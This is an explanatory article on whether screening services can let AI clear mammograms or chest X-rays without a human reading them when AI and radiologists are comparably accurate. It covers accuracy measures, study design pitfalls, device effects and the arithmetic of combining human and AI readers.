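# Relying on an AI Diagnosis Without a Human Check When AI and Experts Are Comparably Accurate

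## What does it mean to rely blindly on an AI diagnosis?

Radiologists diagnose disease from images of the inside of the body. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now interpret some of these images about as accurately as specialists can. Developers train such a system on a large archive of past images with known diagnoses. The trained system then returns a score, a marked region or a verdict for each new image. Much of the evidence comes from breast cancer screening, where there are many images and too few people to read them. The UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* cites a forecast that the shortfall will reach 40% by 2028. If the software is as good as the specialist, this raises the question of whether the specialist still needs to check the images.

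Relying blindly on an AI diagnosis means accepting it as the decision on a patient without any human independently assessing the case. For example, software classes a woman's breast X-ray as normal, and the screening service sends her the all-clear without a radiologist looking at the image.

The word "blind" can mislead because it could mean either that no human has looked at this patient's image, or that nobody has measured how often the system errs on similar patients or monitored whether that has changed. Blind reliance as defined above refers only to the first meaning. The second is less disputed, since hardly anyone defends using an unchecked system on patients.

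*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement of five radiology societies, describes how a hospital can check an AI system. The hospital tests the software on its own patients' images before using it. Afterwards it watches for unusual month-to-month swings in how often the software reports a disease, or it regularly runs the software on a fixed set of difficult cases with known answers. To show why this matters, Brady and colleagues cite a commercial breast screening product whose recall rate changed so much after an update that its users had to reset the decision threshold. These checks are separate from human review of each image, so a hospital can do all of them and still let the software clear a woman's images unread, or it can have a radiologist read every image alongside software that nobody has tested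 locally.

Checking the system, though, serves a different purpose from checking each case. Brady and colleagues suggest judging the risk from AI errors by how often they occur, how likely someone in the workflow is to notice them, how likely that person is to correct them, and how much harm they cause if uncorrected. Checks on the system mostly address how often errors occur. Under blind reliance, there is almost no chance that anyone will notice an individual error at the time, so a defence of the practice has to show that the errors are rare or mild enough compared with those that would remain after a human reading.

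### How mammograms and chest X-rays are read

Mammography is X-ray imaging of the breast. Screening programmes offer it to women without symptoms, and the only decision about each woman is whether to recall her, which means calling her back for further tests. A reader is a person or AI system that interprets the image and gives a verdict. In the UK, human readers include specially trained radiographers as well as doctors, and *AI in breast screening mammography* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2022) puts the minimum for each of them at 5,000 screening mammograms a year.

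The UK's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years and uses double reading, in which two readers each give a verdict on the same mammogram. Difficult cases then go to arbitration, a further human decision. Some NHS centres arbitrate only when the two readers disagree, while others arbitrate every proposed recall. Norway also sends a case to consensus or arbitration when both readers are positive, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, so the programme may decide not to recall a woman even though two radiologists flagged her. Double reading is standard in most organised European programmes because it finds more cancers, although it doubles the amount of reading. American programmes commonly use a single reader.

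A second reading isn't always independent of the first. De Vries and colleagues note that UK practice varies on whether the second reader can see the first reader's opinion. In the Skåne region of Sweden the second reader does see it, according to the recommendations for the European Society of Breast Imaging by Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) in *ESR Essentials*. A second opinion that relies on the first adds less information than one formed separately, and this is also true when one of the readers is a machine.

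A chest X-ray shows the lungs, the heart and the bones around them, and doctors use it to look for different diseases than a mammogram. Outside special programmes such as tuberculosis screening, they order it for people who already have symptoms, such as a cough, breathlessness or chest pain, or a known illness to follow. Typically one radiologist reads it and writes a report. In teaching hospitals a trainee may write the first draft and a senior colleague correct it, but there is usually no second independent reading and no arbitration. A normal screening mammogram means only that the reader saw no sign of one disease, whereas a normal chest X-ray means no pneumonia, collapsed lung, fluid, enlarged heart, suspicious nodule or many other problems. Software that clears chest X-rays therefore has many more ways to be wrong.

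### Measuring a reader

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening, 60 of them have breast cancer, and one reader, human or AI, reads all the mammograms. That cancer rate of 0.6% is slightly above the 0.5% that *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) gives as typical for European programmes that screen every two years.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reader flags. At 80% sensitivity, the reader finds 48 of the 60 cancers and misses 12. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the reader clears. At 95% specificity, the reader clears 9,443 of the 9,940 healthy women and recalls the other 497 unnecessarily.

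| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader recalls | 48 | 497 | 545 |
| Reader clears | 12 | 9,443 | 9,455 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

The recall rate is the share of all screened women whom the programme calls back, here 545 out of 10,000, or about 5.5%. Recall rates in real programmes differ a lot. Among the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, the rate for ordinary reading without AI was about 2% in one Swedish trial and nearly 12% at three American centres.

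Positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who have cancer, here 48 out of 545, or about 9%. Ten of every eleven recalls are therefore false alarms, even though the reader has 95% specificity. Healthy women outnumber women with cancer by about 166 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than there are true cases. An all-clear is much more reliable. Of the 9,455 women whom the reader clears, 12 have cancer, or about 1 in 790.

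A single accuracy figure doesn't show any of this. The reader above gives the right verdict on 94.9% of the women. Someone who cleared every woman without looking at an image would be right 99.4% of the time but would find no cancer. Any claim that an AI is as accurate as a radiologist therefore needs at least two numbers, sensitivity and specificity.

Those two numbers also trade off against each other. An AI system usually produces a score, and somebody has to pick the cut-off above which it counts as positive. Sossavi and colleagues include a Danish simulation by Elhakim and colleagues that paired the same software with one radiologist at two cut-offs. The pair found 5.53 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 3.36% of the women at one cut-off, compared with 5.13 and 2.71% at the other.

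A further difficulty is that nobody knows about the 12 missed cancers on the day of the screen. Some will show up as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Not every interval cancer was missed, since some were not visible at the first screen. Schiaffino and colleagues illustrate one in a 66-year-old woman whom the original readers did not recall. Four months later she felt a lump. It was unrelated to the cancer, but doctors investigating it found a 6 mm invasive tumour in a spot that an AI system had marked on the screening images. Other missed cancers are not found until the next screening round. So a programme that relies blindly on all-clears learns within weeks that a recall was unnecessary, but it may need two or three years to learn that an all-clear was wrong, which is the worse error.

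### Who reads what

People and software can divide the reading in several ways. One is ordinary practice, in which a human reads alone and there is no AI to rely on.

When the AI acts as an adviser, a clinician sees its answer and then decides. In mammography, the AI's output often appears as marks and scores laid over the image and doesn't count as a separate vote. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calls this the dominant arrangement and identifies a procedural weakness in it, which is that the human decides after seeing the output and so must tell good advice from bad. Blind reliance can therefore occur even when the clinician formally makes the decision. *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* uses the term over-reliance for doctors who follow whatever the AI offers and ignore their own evaluation. A physician interviewed for *Physicians' Attitudes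 Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* predicted doing this: "I simply wouldn't check it anymore because I would just blindly rely on it." So a radiologist's signature on a report does not prove that the radiologist assessed the case independently.

An AI acting as an independent reader gives its own verdict, and the service combines it with the verdict of a human who hasn't seen the AI's. In the most common configuration in Sossavi and colleagues' review, the AI replaces one of the two human readers, and another specialist arbitrates when it disagrees with the remaining one. A simpler version has no arbitration and recalls any woman whom either reader flags, so the AI can cause a recall the radiologist opposed. The reliance still isn't blind, because a human has assessed every case. An independent AI can also add to the human work. In the UK's GEMINI study, described in *Prospective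 evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read every mammogram as usual and a third settled disagreements, all without access to the AI's opinion. When they decided against recall but the AI disagreed, two or three senior readers looked again.

Under AI triage, the AI's score determines how many humans, if any, read a case. In MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, so every examination had at least one human reader.

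Other triage schemes let the software clear the lowest-scoring examinations without a radiologist reading them. Triage then becomes autonomous AI for clearly normal cases, and reliance is blind for the women in that group, although radiologists read everyone else's images as usual. Across the gate-keeping studies in the review by Sossavi and colleagues, the unread share ranged from 20% to 70%. What counts as "clearly normal" is therefore partly a choice. In one of the Swedish simulations, the researchers set the cut-off in advance so that about half of all examinations would go unread.

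Some schemes also automate decisions at the top of the scale. In a Danish simulation by Lauritzen and colleagues, the software cleared women with low scores, recalled those with very high scores and left the rest to two radiologists. Both automated decisions count as blind reliance, but a recalled woman soon meets clinicians who examine her and take more images, while a cleared woman goes home without these further checks.

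The last arrangement is autonomous AI for all cases, where the software reads everything and its output is final. Several studies have calculated how this would perform, but Sossavi and colleagues left those results out of their pooled analysis because, they said, it has no direct counterpart in clinical practice. Elsewhere in medicine, a few systems already issue results that no human checks. De Vries and colleagues surveyed 87 accredited UK screening readers in 2020, and respondents objected to replacing all human readers, approved of replacing one of the two, and were divided over triage.

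Published labels don't reliably show which arrangement a study tested. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* uses "standalone" for an AI that takes over the decisions of one of two radiologists. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* uses "AI-standalone" for an AI that interprets the mammogram with no human reader at the initial stage, and "AI-companion" for one that replaces one of two readers. De Vries and colleagues use "companion" for software that specialists consult on demand while still reading everything themselves.

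The label "autonomous" also doesn't show whether reliance on an AI is blind. The American Medical Association, which maintains the code set American doctors use to describe their services, divides medical AI into assistive, augmentative and autonomous software in *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026. At the lowest of the three autonomous levels, a physician must still accept or reject the software's recommendation. At the middle level, the physician gets a chance to stop the action before it happens. At the highest, the software starts the action itself and continues unless a physician steps in. Even a physician who must approve a recommendation can do so without examining the image behind it. It therefore matters who, if anyone, looks at the cases the system clears.

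### Forbidden, admissible, required

Whether an arrangement involves blind reliance is a question of fact, separate from whether such reliance is forbidden, admissible or required. It is forbidden if a clinician does wrong by accepting the AI's output unchecked. It is admissible if the clinician may accept the output unchecked but is equally free to read the case first. It is required if the clinician does wrong by insisting on a separate reading or by overriding the result. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, uses a similar division when she asks when doctors may, must or must not use or rely on AI under English law.

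*Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues that if AI surpasses clinicians at key tasks, doctors will have an "epistemic obligation" to defer to it, meaning an obligation based on the AI being more likely to be right. Reducing errors is much of the point of medical AI, and a doctor who overrules a more reliable system on a hunch will, on average, add errors. But when the AI and the clinician are about equally accurate, this argument gives neither a reason to defer to the other. A requirement to defer to the AI would then need some other support, such as the value of the time saved.

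Berz denies that doctors have a duty to rely on an AI system just because it outperforms doctors on average. Such a system may not outperform a particular doctor on a particular patient, and she would require regulatory approval, endorsement by a body such as the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, and an output that the doctor can interpret. This is an objection to making reliance compulsory. It does not show that reliance is forbidden, but people writing about medical AI often confuse the two conclusions. Berz accepts that a doctor who follows an endorsed system will ordinarily be acting reasonably, though grave cases may also call for conventional tests.

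Permission to rely blindly on an AI can also cover only some of its diagnoses. A screening service might find it admissible to leave the lowest-scoring half of mammograms unread by a doctor, but forbidden to do so for the rest. Individual clinicians rarely make this choice in a screening programme. The service makes it for thousands of women at once when it sets the cut-off score below which no doctor reads the mammogram.

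## When are an AI and a human expert comparably accurate?

The argument for letting software clear mammograms without a radiologist reading them usually starts from the claim that the software is as accurate as a radiologist. To test that claim, researchers have to decide which radiologists to compare it with, which images to use, where to set the software's cut-off, what counts as a cancer and how large a difference in accuracy to tolerate. Depending on those decisions, the same software can appear more or less accurate than the radiologists.

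### Equal scores, different errors

Take the earlier example of 10,000 women, 60 of them with breast cancer, and compare its reader, here called Reader A, with two others.

| | Cancers found | Cancers missed | Healthy women recalled | Overall accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 48 | 12 | 497 | 94.9% | 87.5% |
| Reader B | 36 | 24 | 485 | 94.9% | 77.6% |
| Reader C | 54 | 6 | 1,491 | 85.0% | 87.5% |

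Readers A and B both give 9,491 women the right verdict, so their overall accuracy is the same. But B misses twice as many cancers as A, and the only benefit is 12 fewer unnecessary recalls. Overall accuracy treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall as equally bad, which few people running a screening programme would accept.

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. On this measure A ties with C, who finds six more cancers but recalls 994 more healthy women, or about 166 unnecessary recalls for each extra cancer. They tie because there are about 166 healthy women for each woman with cancer, not because anyone judged that trade-off fair to patients or manageable for clinics.

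Many studies instead report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a system gives a random image with cancer a higher score than a random image without. A perfect system has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5. The AUC doesn't depend on any one cut-off. This makes it useful for comparing systems that score on different scales, but it also means a clinic can't tell from the AUC how many cancers a system will miss at the cut-off the clinic uses. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) warns that two systems can have the same AUC and behave very differently at that cut-off.

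### Which human readers?

An AI that beats the average radiologist may still be worse than many individual radiologists. Schiaffino and colleagues cite a system that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists, so 39 or 40 of them did at least as well as the system.

A team's reading can also differ from that of one person working alone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography system on past images from 115,973 women at five UK screening services. It compared the AI with the first reader, the second reader and the final decision after arbitration. The researchers, who included Google staff, used the first reader as their main comparison because that was the fairest match for a typical human reader.

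The AI would have recalled 6.5% of the women. First readers wanted to recall 5.5%, and the services recalled 4.0% after second reading and arbitration. Per 10,000 women, the AI would recall about 100 more than a first reader and about 250 more than the whole team. Arbitration can reject some of these extra recalls if the AI is one of two readers, but not if it decides alone. An assessment of blind reliance should therefore compare the AI with the team's final decision.

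### How close is close enough?

No study can prove that an AI and a human expert are exactly equally accurate. In a non-inferiority test, researchers set a margin in advance, which is the largest shortfall in the AI's accuracy they will tolerate. They then estimate the difference in accuracy and its confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data. The AI passes if even the worst end of that range is within the margin.

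Kelly and colleagues set the margin at five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity, which they describe as strict compared with earlier screening research. For Reader A, losing five points of sensitivity would mean finding 45 cancers instead of 48, and losing five points of specificity would mean recalling 994 healthy women instead of 497. So an AI could nearly double the false alarms and still count as non-inferior. Google's system was well inside the margin, with a specificity of 94.3% against the first readers' 95.2%, but Kelly and colleagues caution that small changes in specificity can mean large changes in the number of women sent for needless tests.

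An AI can also fail a non-inferiority test without being worse. Among women from the most deprived tenth of areas, the AI's sensitivity was seven percentage points higher than the first readers'. But the group had few cancers, so the confidence interval ran from 10 points worse to 24 points better, and the AI failed the test. This result is inconclusive and isn't evidence of harm.

### What counts as a cancer?

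Researchers score any reader against a reference standard, their method for deciding who really had the disease. They usually rely on a biopsy for women who were recalled, and on whether cancer later develops for women who got the all-clear.

If researchers don't wait for those later diagnoses and count only the cancers that the original screening found, the screening team scores 100%, because any cancer it missed is not in the data. An AI tested on the same images can at best match that score.

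Kelly and colleagues followed up for 39 months, long enough to include the next three-yearly screen. The table groups the cancers in their study by when doctors found them. The AI's counts are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| When doctors found the cancer | Cancers | Flagged by the AI at the first screen |
|---|---|---|
| At that screen | 876 | 800 (91.3%) |
| Before the next screen | 336 | 84 (25.0%) |
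| At the next screen | 789 | 198 (25.1%) |
| All within 39 months | 2,001 | 1,082 (54.1%) |

Of the cancers found at the screen, the AI detected 91% and the screening team detected 100%. Over 39 months, the AI had a higher sensitivity than first readers (54.1% compared with 43.7%) and than the final decision after arbitration. For invasive cancers alone, the AI flagged 54%, compared with 46% for the final decision. Both comparisons used the same software and images.

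De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues found the same drop in another UK evaluation, *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (2023). The AI would have recalled 91.4% of the women whose cancers were found at screening but only 34.1% of those with interval cancers.

Longer follow-up is fairer to the AI, but it can also overstate the AI's accuracy. Google's system marked the exact spot in only 58% of the cases where it flagged a woman who later had an interval cancer, so some of its successes may have been luck. Even a correct mark might not have led to an earlier diagnosis, because a tumour can be too small to confirm at the time. Follow-up can also understate the AI's accuracy, because a woman whom the AI flagged and the humans cleared counts as a false alarm if she has no diagnosis during follow-up, even though nobody investigated the spot.

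### Test sets and screening populations

An early, widely reported comparison used PERFORMS, a test set of difficult past cases that the UK's screening readers regularly sit as a quality check. Researchers at the University of Nottingham gave 120 of these cases to Lunit's commercial AI and compared it with 552 human readers. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* (2023) reports that the human readers averaged 90% sensitivity and 76% specificity, while the AI had 91% sensitivity and 77% specificity.

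The AI achieved those figures at cut-offs of around 3 on its scale of 0 to 100, which the researchers had chosen to match the average human. The developer recommended a cut-off of about 10. Health Imaging's *AI proves a qualified second reader for screening mammography* reports that the AI's sensitivity there was 84% and its specificity 89%, so it missed more cancers but raised fewer false alarms than at the researchers' cut-offs. Even a small change in the cut-off can change the result for a single patient. The AI flagged one cancer at a cut-off of 2.91 and missed it at 3.06.

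The researchers found no significant difference between 84% and 90% sensitivity, but the test included only 70 breasts with cancer. The uncertainty around the AI's 84% is therefore about nine points either way, and the test could easily have missed a real disadvantage. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison by the same group, used 600 cases and 1,258 readers and received funding from Lunit. At the developer's cut-off, the AI's sensitivity was 88.7% against 87.5% for the average human, and its specificity was 87.4% against 79.2%. This is much better evidence that the AI matches the average reader on test cases.

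It is less clear whether the AI matches human readers in everyday practice. About a quarter of the breasts in these tests contained cancer, compared with fewer than 1% of women at an ordinary screening. In the 2023 test, readers wrongly recalled 24% of the breasts without cancer, while the first readers in Kelly and colleagues' data wrongly recalled about 5% of healthy women. The test cases were deliberately hard, and readers who know that a test includes many cancers have good reason to be more suspicious than usual.

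A 2023 meta-analysis by Yoon and colleagues suggests that the comparison depends heavily on whether radiologists are reading for research or in their own clinics. According to AuntMinnie's *AI matches radiologist performance on mammo, DBT exams*, the AI did better than radiologists in studies where they read selected cases for research, with a pooled AUC of 0.87 against 0.81. In studies that used radiologists' past decisions in real clinics, the AI had 0.89 and the radiologists 0.96, but the difference was not statistically significant. The radiologists' AUC was 0.15 higher in the clinic studies than in the research studies, while the AI's was almost the same. Some of that rise probably reflects how radiologists behave in their own clinics, and some of it the advantage they get when their own recalls determine which cancers are found.

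In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles published one of the largest American comparisons. They ran a commercial AI, Transpara, on 26,693 standard mammograms taken between 2010 and 2019, and on 4,824 examinations with tomosynthesis, which builds up a layered picture of the breast. AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* gives these figures for the standard mammograms:

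| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 88.6% | 93.3% | 7.2% |
| AI, recalling only elevated risk | 74.4% | 86.3% | 14.0% |
| AI, recalling intermediate and elevated risk | 94.0% | 58.6% | 41.8% |

With the stricter cut-off, the AI missed more cancers than the radiologists and recalled nearly twice as many women. With the looser cut-off, it found more cancers but would have recalled two in five women.

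The researchers stressed that the AI's all-clears were almost as reliable as the radiologists', correct 99.8% or 99.9% of the time. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because in the earlier example, giving every woman the all-clear without examining any of them would be correct 99.4% of the time.

The study probably underestimates the AI's sensitivity. *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (Imaging Technology News, 2025) reports that the researchers counted cancers diagnosed within one year of the screen. Many of those diagnoses must have begun with a radiologist's recall. The higher recall rate is harder to attribute to the study's design, though the AI could not compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, as radiologists do. *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) adds that all the images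 came from one centre and one manufacturer's machines. The software was version 1.7.1, and its maker had released version 2.1 by the time the study appeared.

Ciurescu and colleagues' review, published in September 2026, is the newest systematic review of AI reading mammograms by itself. Across 14 studies and 1.2 million examinations, the pooled AUC was 0.890. However, they would expect a new study's AUC to fall between 0.731, which is clearly worse than an average radiologist, and 0.960, which is nearly perfect. They conclude that a programme can't assume the average will apply to its own patients.

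Nine of the studies gave enough detail to pool sensitivity and specificity, which came to 73.3% and 92.4%. Three of the nine set the AI's cut-off to match human specificity, and four used a cut-off built into the product. The other two chose the best cut-off using the same data they tested the AI on, which inflates their results. Ciurescu and colleagues judge the pooled sensitivity to be about as good as one human reader's and well below that of double reading with arbitration. However, ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective Swedish study, found AI alone non-inferior for cancer detection.

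### Chest X-rays

There is much less evidence on chest X-rays. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, includes three studies of AI reading them alone. Sensitivity was 64.4% for any abnormality, 95.0% for critical findings, and 90% for lung cancer, though the lung cancer figure is based on ten cancers. The reviewers could not sensibly combine results for such different targets, and they rated the strength of the evidence as low.

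The reference standard is also a bigger problem, because many chest findings never lead to a biopsy. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* used chest specialists' reports as the reference standard for nine conditions, so the AI was counted as wrong whenever it disagreed with the specialists, even if they were mistaken.

A large Japanese screening study has a similar weakness. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (Yoshida, Takamatsu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,847 X-rays on which double reading had raised a suspicion of lung cancer, and treated the expert second reader's verdict as correct. First readers had detected 59.3% of the suspicious areas, while three AI models detected between 62.5% and 77.3%, and all three passed a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin. But the suspected cancers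 were not confirmed, and an AI got no credit for finding a tumour that both human readers had missed.

The three models also produced 65 to 147 false marks per 1,000 normal X-rays, compared with 2 for the first readers. That gap may be exaggerated, because the researchers drew the normal X-rays from those that the human readers had already judged normal. This would have excluded most of the humans' false alarms from the count.

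An independent test avoids this circularity. In *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, Damar and Yaman (2026) compared chest X-ray readings by an AI and one emergency physician with CT scans, which show the chest in cross-section. All 920 patients had the scan within four hours of the X-ray. But doctors order CT scans for a reason, so these patients are unlikely to resemble everyone who has a chest X-ray.

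### What an average can hide

Even a fair comparison in the right population gives an average, and the AI may do much better for some patients than for others. In Kelly and colleagues' study, the AI would have recalled 7.1% of women at their first screen, against 11.8% for first readers, while finding slightly more cancers. At later screens, it would have recalled more women than the humans did, probably because human readers can check a returning woman's earlier images.

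Nobody knows whether AI and experts are comparably accurate for other groups. Only seven of the 26 studies in Ciurescu and colleagues' review gave separate results by breast density, although dense tissue can hide tumours and makes mammograms harder to read. Kelly and colleagues saw no consistent pattern of worse performance by age, ethnicity or deprivation, but their data included only 21 cancers among women of mixed ethnicity. They estimate that a reliable check needs 150 to 200 cancers found at screening in each group, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations.

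An AI's accuracy also depends on the X-ray machine. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one commercial AI on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of machine. With the same cut-off for all three, sensitivity was 83.8% overall. It was 90.5% on the Siemens and GE machines but only 65.7% on the Philips machine, whose images received much lower scores. According to the AI's manufacturer, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

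A separate cut-off for the Philips machine raised the AI's sensitivity on that machine's images to 77.1%, but two radiologists and a consensus meeting had reached 94.3% on the same images. These figures are imprecise because they are based on only 35 cancers. Still, Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme might have to stop using an AI on some machines.

Changing an existing machine can have the same effect as introducing a new one. De Vries and colleagues found that the AI's recall rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography equipment, although the AI itself hadn't changed. Kelly and colleagues had a similar problem when they ran Google's system at two London services without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its cut-offs using images from about eight years earlier. In the first weeks, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3%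 at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first readers. After the team reset the cut-offs, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, the latter still about twice the first readers' rate.

Updating an AI can also change its accuracy. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The newer version was better overall, giving its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Of the 200 interval cancers, nearly the same number got the highest score from each version, 90 from the old and 89 from the new, but the update had raised 23 to that score and dropped 24 others below it.

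## When can a human and an AI together be more accurate than either alone?

If an AI and a radiologist are equally accurate, a screening service will get the same number of errors whichever one makes the decisions. Using both might produce fewer errors than either would alone, an effect researchers call complementarity. That potential gain is a strong reason to keep a human reading scans, but its size depends on the cases where the two disagree.

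### Counting the disagreements

Suppose a human and an AI each give the right yes-or-no verdict on 80% of cases, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. Both are right on 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). They disagree on the remaining 32%, where one of them is right.

If verdicts stand whenever the two agree, the final accuracy depends on r, the share of disagreements that end with the right verdict:

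final accuracy = 0.64 + 0.32r

Settling each disagreement by coin toss gives r = 0.5 and a final accuracy of 80%, the same as either reader alone. Always siding with the same reader, whether the human or the AI, also gives 80%. Settling every disagreement correctly would give 96%. If a third independent reader who is right 80% of the time settled the disagreements, accuracy would be 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.8, or 89.6%.

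A second reading improves accuracy only if the service can settle disagreements better than a coin toss would. To settle them, it might use a third opinion, the patient's earlier images, or a record of which reader tends to be right about that kind of case.

### Error overlap

In practice, human and AI errors are rarely independent. Dense tissue can hide a tumour from both, and a harmless shadow can look suspicious to both. Error overlap is the extent to which the human and the AI are wrong on the same cases. For two equally accurate readers with any amount of overlap, the formula becomes:

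final accuracy = a + d(r − 0.5)

Here a is the accuracy of each reader and d is the share of cases on which the readers disagree. Because the readers are equally accurate, each is right in half of the disagreements, so both are right on a − d/2 of all cases. The table shows the results for two readers who are each right 80% of the time.

| Cases where they disagree | Both right | Both wrong | Accuracy if every disagreement is settled correctly | Accuracy if 80% are settled correctly |
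|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| 32% (independent errors) | 64% | 4% | 96% | 89.6% |
| 10% | 75% | 15% | 85% | 83% |
| 0% | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |

If they disagree on only 10% of cases, settling every disagreement correctly gives just 85% accuracy, because both are wrong on another 15% and nobody has a reason to recheck those cases. The figures in the last column are also optimistic, because cases that divide two readers are probably harder than average, and a third reader who is right 80% of the time overall may do worse on them.

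In UK data from Kelly and colleagues, the screening team and Google's AI missed many of the same cancers. Of the 2,001 cancers that doctors found within 39 months, both caught 800 at the first screen and both missed 843. They disagreed on the other 358, or 18%. If their errors had been independent, they would have disagreed on about half at the same sensitivities. An arbiter who settled every disagreement correctly would have raised sensitivity only from the AI's 54% to 58%. Some of the shared misses were probably tumours that were not yet visible.

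### Three ways to combine two readers in screening

A screening programme has to apply the formula separately to women with cancer and women without it to keep sensitivity and specificity apart. In the earlier example, 60 of 10,000 women have cancer. The human and the AI each have 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and their errors are independent within each group.

| Rule | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled | Share of recalled women who have cancer |
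|---|---|---|---|
| One reader decides alone | 48 | 497 | 9% |
| Recall if either says so | 57.6 | 969 | 6% |
| Recall only if both say so | 38.4 | 25 | 61% |
| A third reader settles disagreements | 53.8 | 72 | 43% |

Recalling a woman if either reader flags her means that every disagreement leads to a recall, which is right if she has cancer and wrong if she is healthy. The programme finds 9.6 more cancers than a single reader would, but it also raises 472 more false alarms, about 49 for each extra cancer. Recalling women only when both readers flag them cuts false alarms to 25 but misses more than a third of the cancers.

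Only the third reader improves on a single reader in both respects. The two original readers disagree about 19 women with cancer and 944 healthy women, so the third reader has to read about 960 mammograms, roughly a tenth as many as if they read every one.

Some programmes combine these rules. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A consensus meeting then discussed every mammogram that either radiologist found suspicious or that the AI gave its highest score. Any of the three could therefore raise an alarm, but people decided whether to act on it.

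The table makes combining readers look better than it is in practice. With a third reader, the programme would recall 1.3% of women, compared with 5.5% for one reader. In Kelly and colleagues' data, the rate fell only from 5.5% to 4.0%. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* reports a recall rate of 3.2% in Norway, where two radiologists read each mammogram independently.

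Overlap between the readers' errors could explain much of the difference. Suppose the two readers disagree on 10% of the cancers and 4% of the healthy women, with the same sensitivity and specificity as before. A third reader would then bring the totals to 49.8 cancers and 318 false alarms, a recall rate of 3.7%. That is still better than one reader, but the gain in cancers found falls from 5.8 to 1.8.

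### The correction theorem

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out when a combination beats both of its members, without assuming that the two are equally accurate. For each case they record whether the human's own judgement was right, whether the AI was right, and whether the final decision was right. They then define two conditions:

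- **Human correction:** when the final decision sides with the human against the AI, the human is right more often than wrong.
- **Algorithmic correction:** when the final decision sides with the AI against the human, the AI is right more often than wrong.

Their main theorem applies when the final decision never overturns a verdict the human and the AI agree on. In that case, complementarity occurs if and only if both conditions hold.

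The final decision differs from the AI's answer only when it sides with the human against the AI. In each of those cases, the combination gains one correct answer over the AI alone if the human was right and loses one if the human was wrong. The combination is therefore more accurate than the AI exactly when the gains outnumber the losses, that is, when human correction holds. By the same reasoning, it is more accurate than the human exactly when algorithmic correction holds.

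Suppose the two independent readers from the start of this section judge 100 patients. They disagree about 32, and each is right about 16 of them. A clinician settles the disagreements as follows:

| Final decision sides with | Human was right | AI was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| The AI | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 32 |

Siding with the human corrects 13 of the AI's diagnoses and introduces 7 errors, a net gain of 6 correct diagnoses over the AI alone. Siding with the AI corrects 9 of the human's diagnoses and introduces 3 errors, also a net gain of 6 over the human alone. Final accuracy is 86%, 6 points higher than either achieves alone.

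The two gains match because the human and the AI are equally accurate. The "human was right" and "AI was right" columns must therefore have the same total, so 13 + 3 = 7 + 9, and rearranging gives 13 − 7 = 9 − 3. The same holds for any numbers at equal accuracy, so human correction and algorithmic correction become a single condition, that more than half of the disagreements end with the right verdict (r > 0.5 in the formula above).

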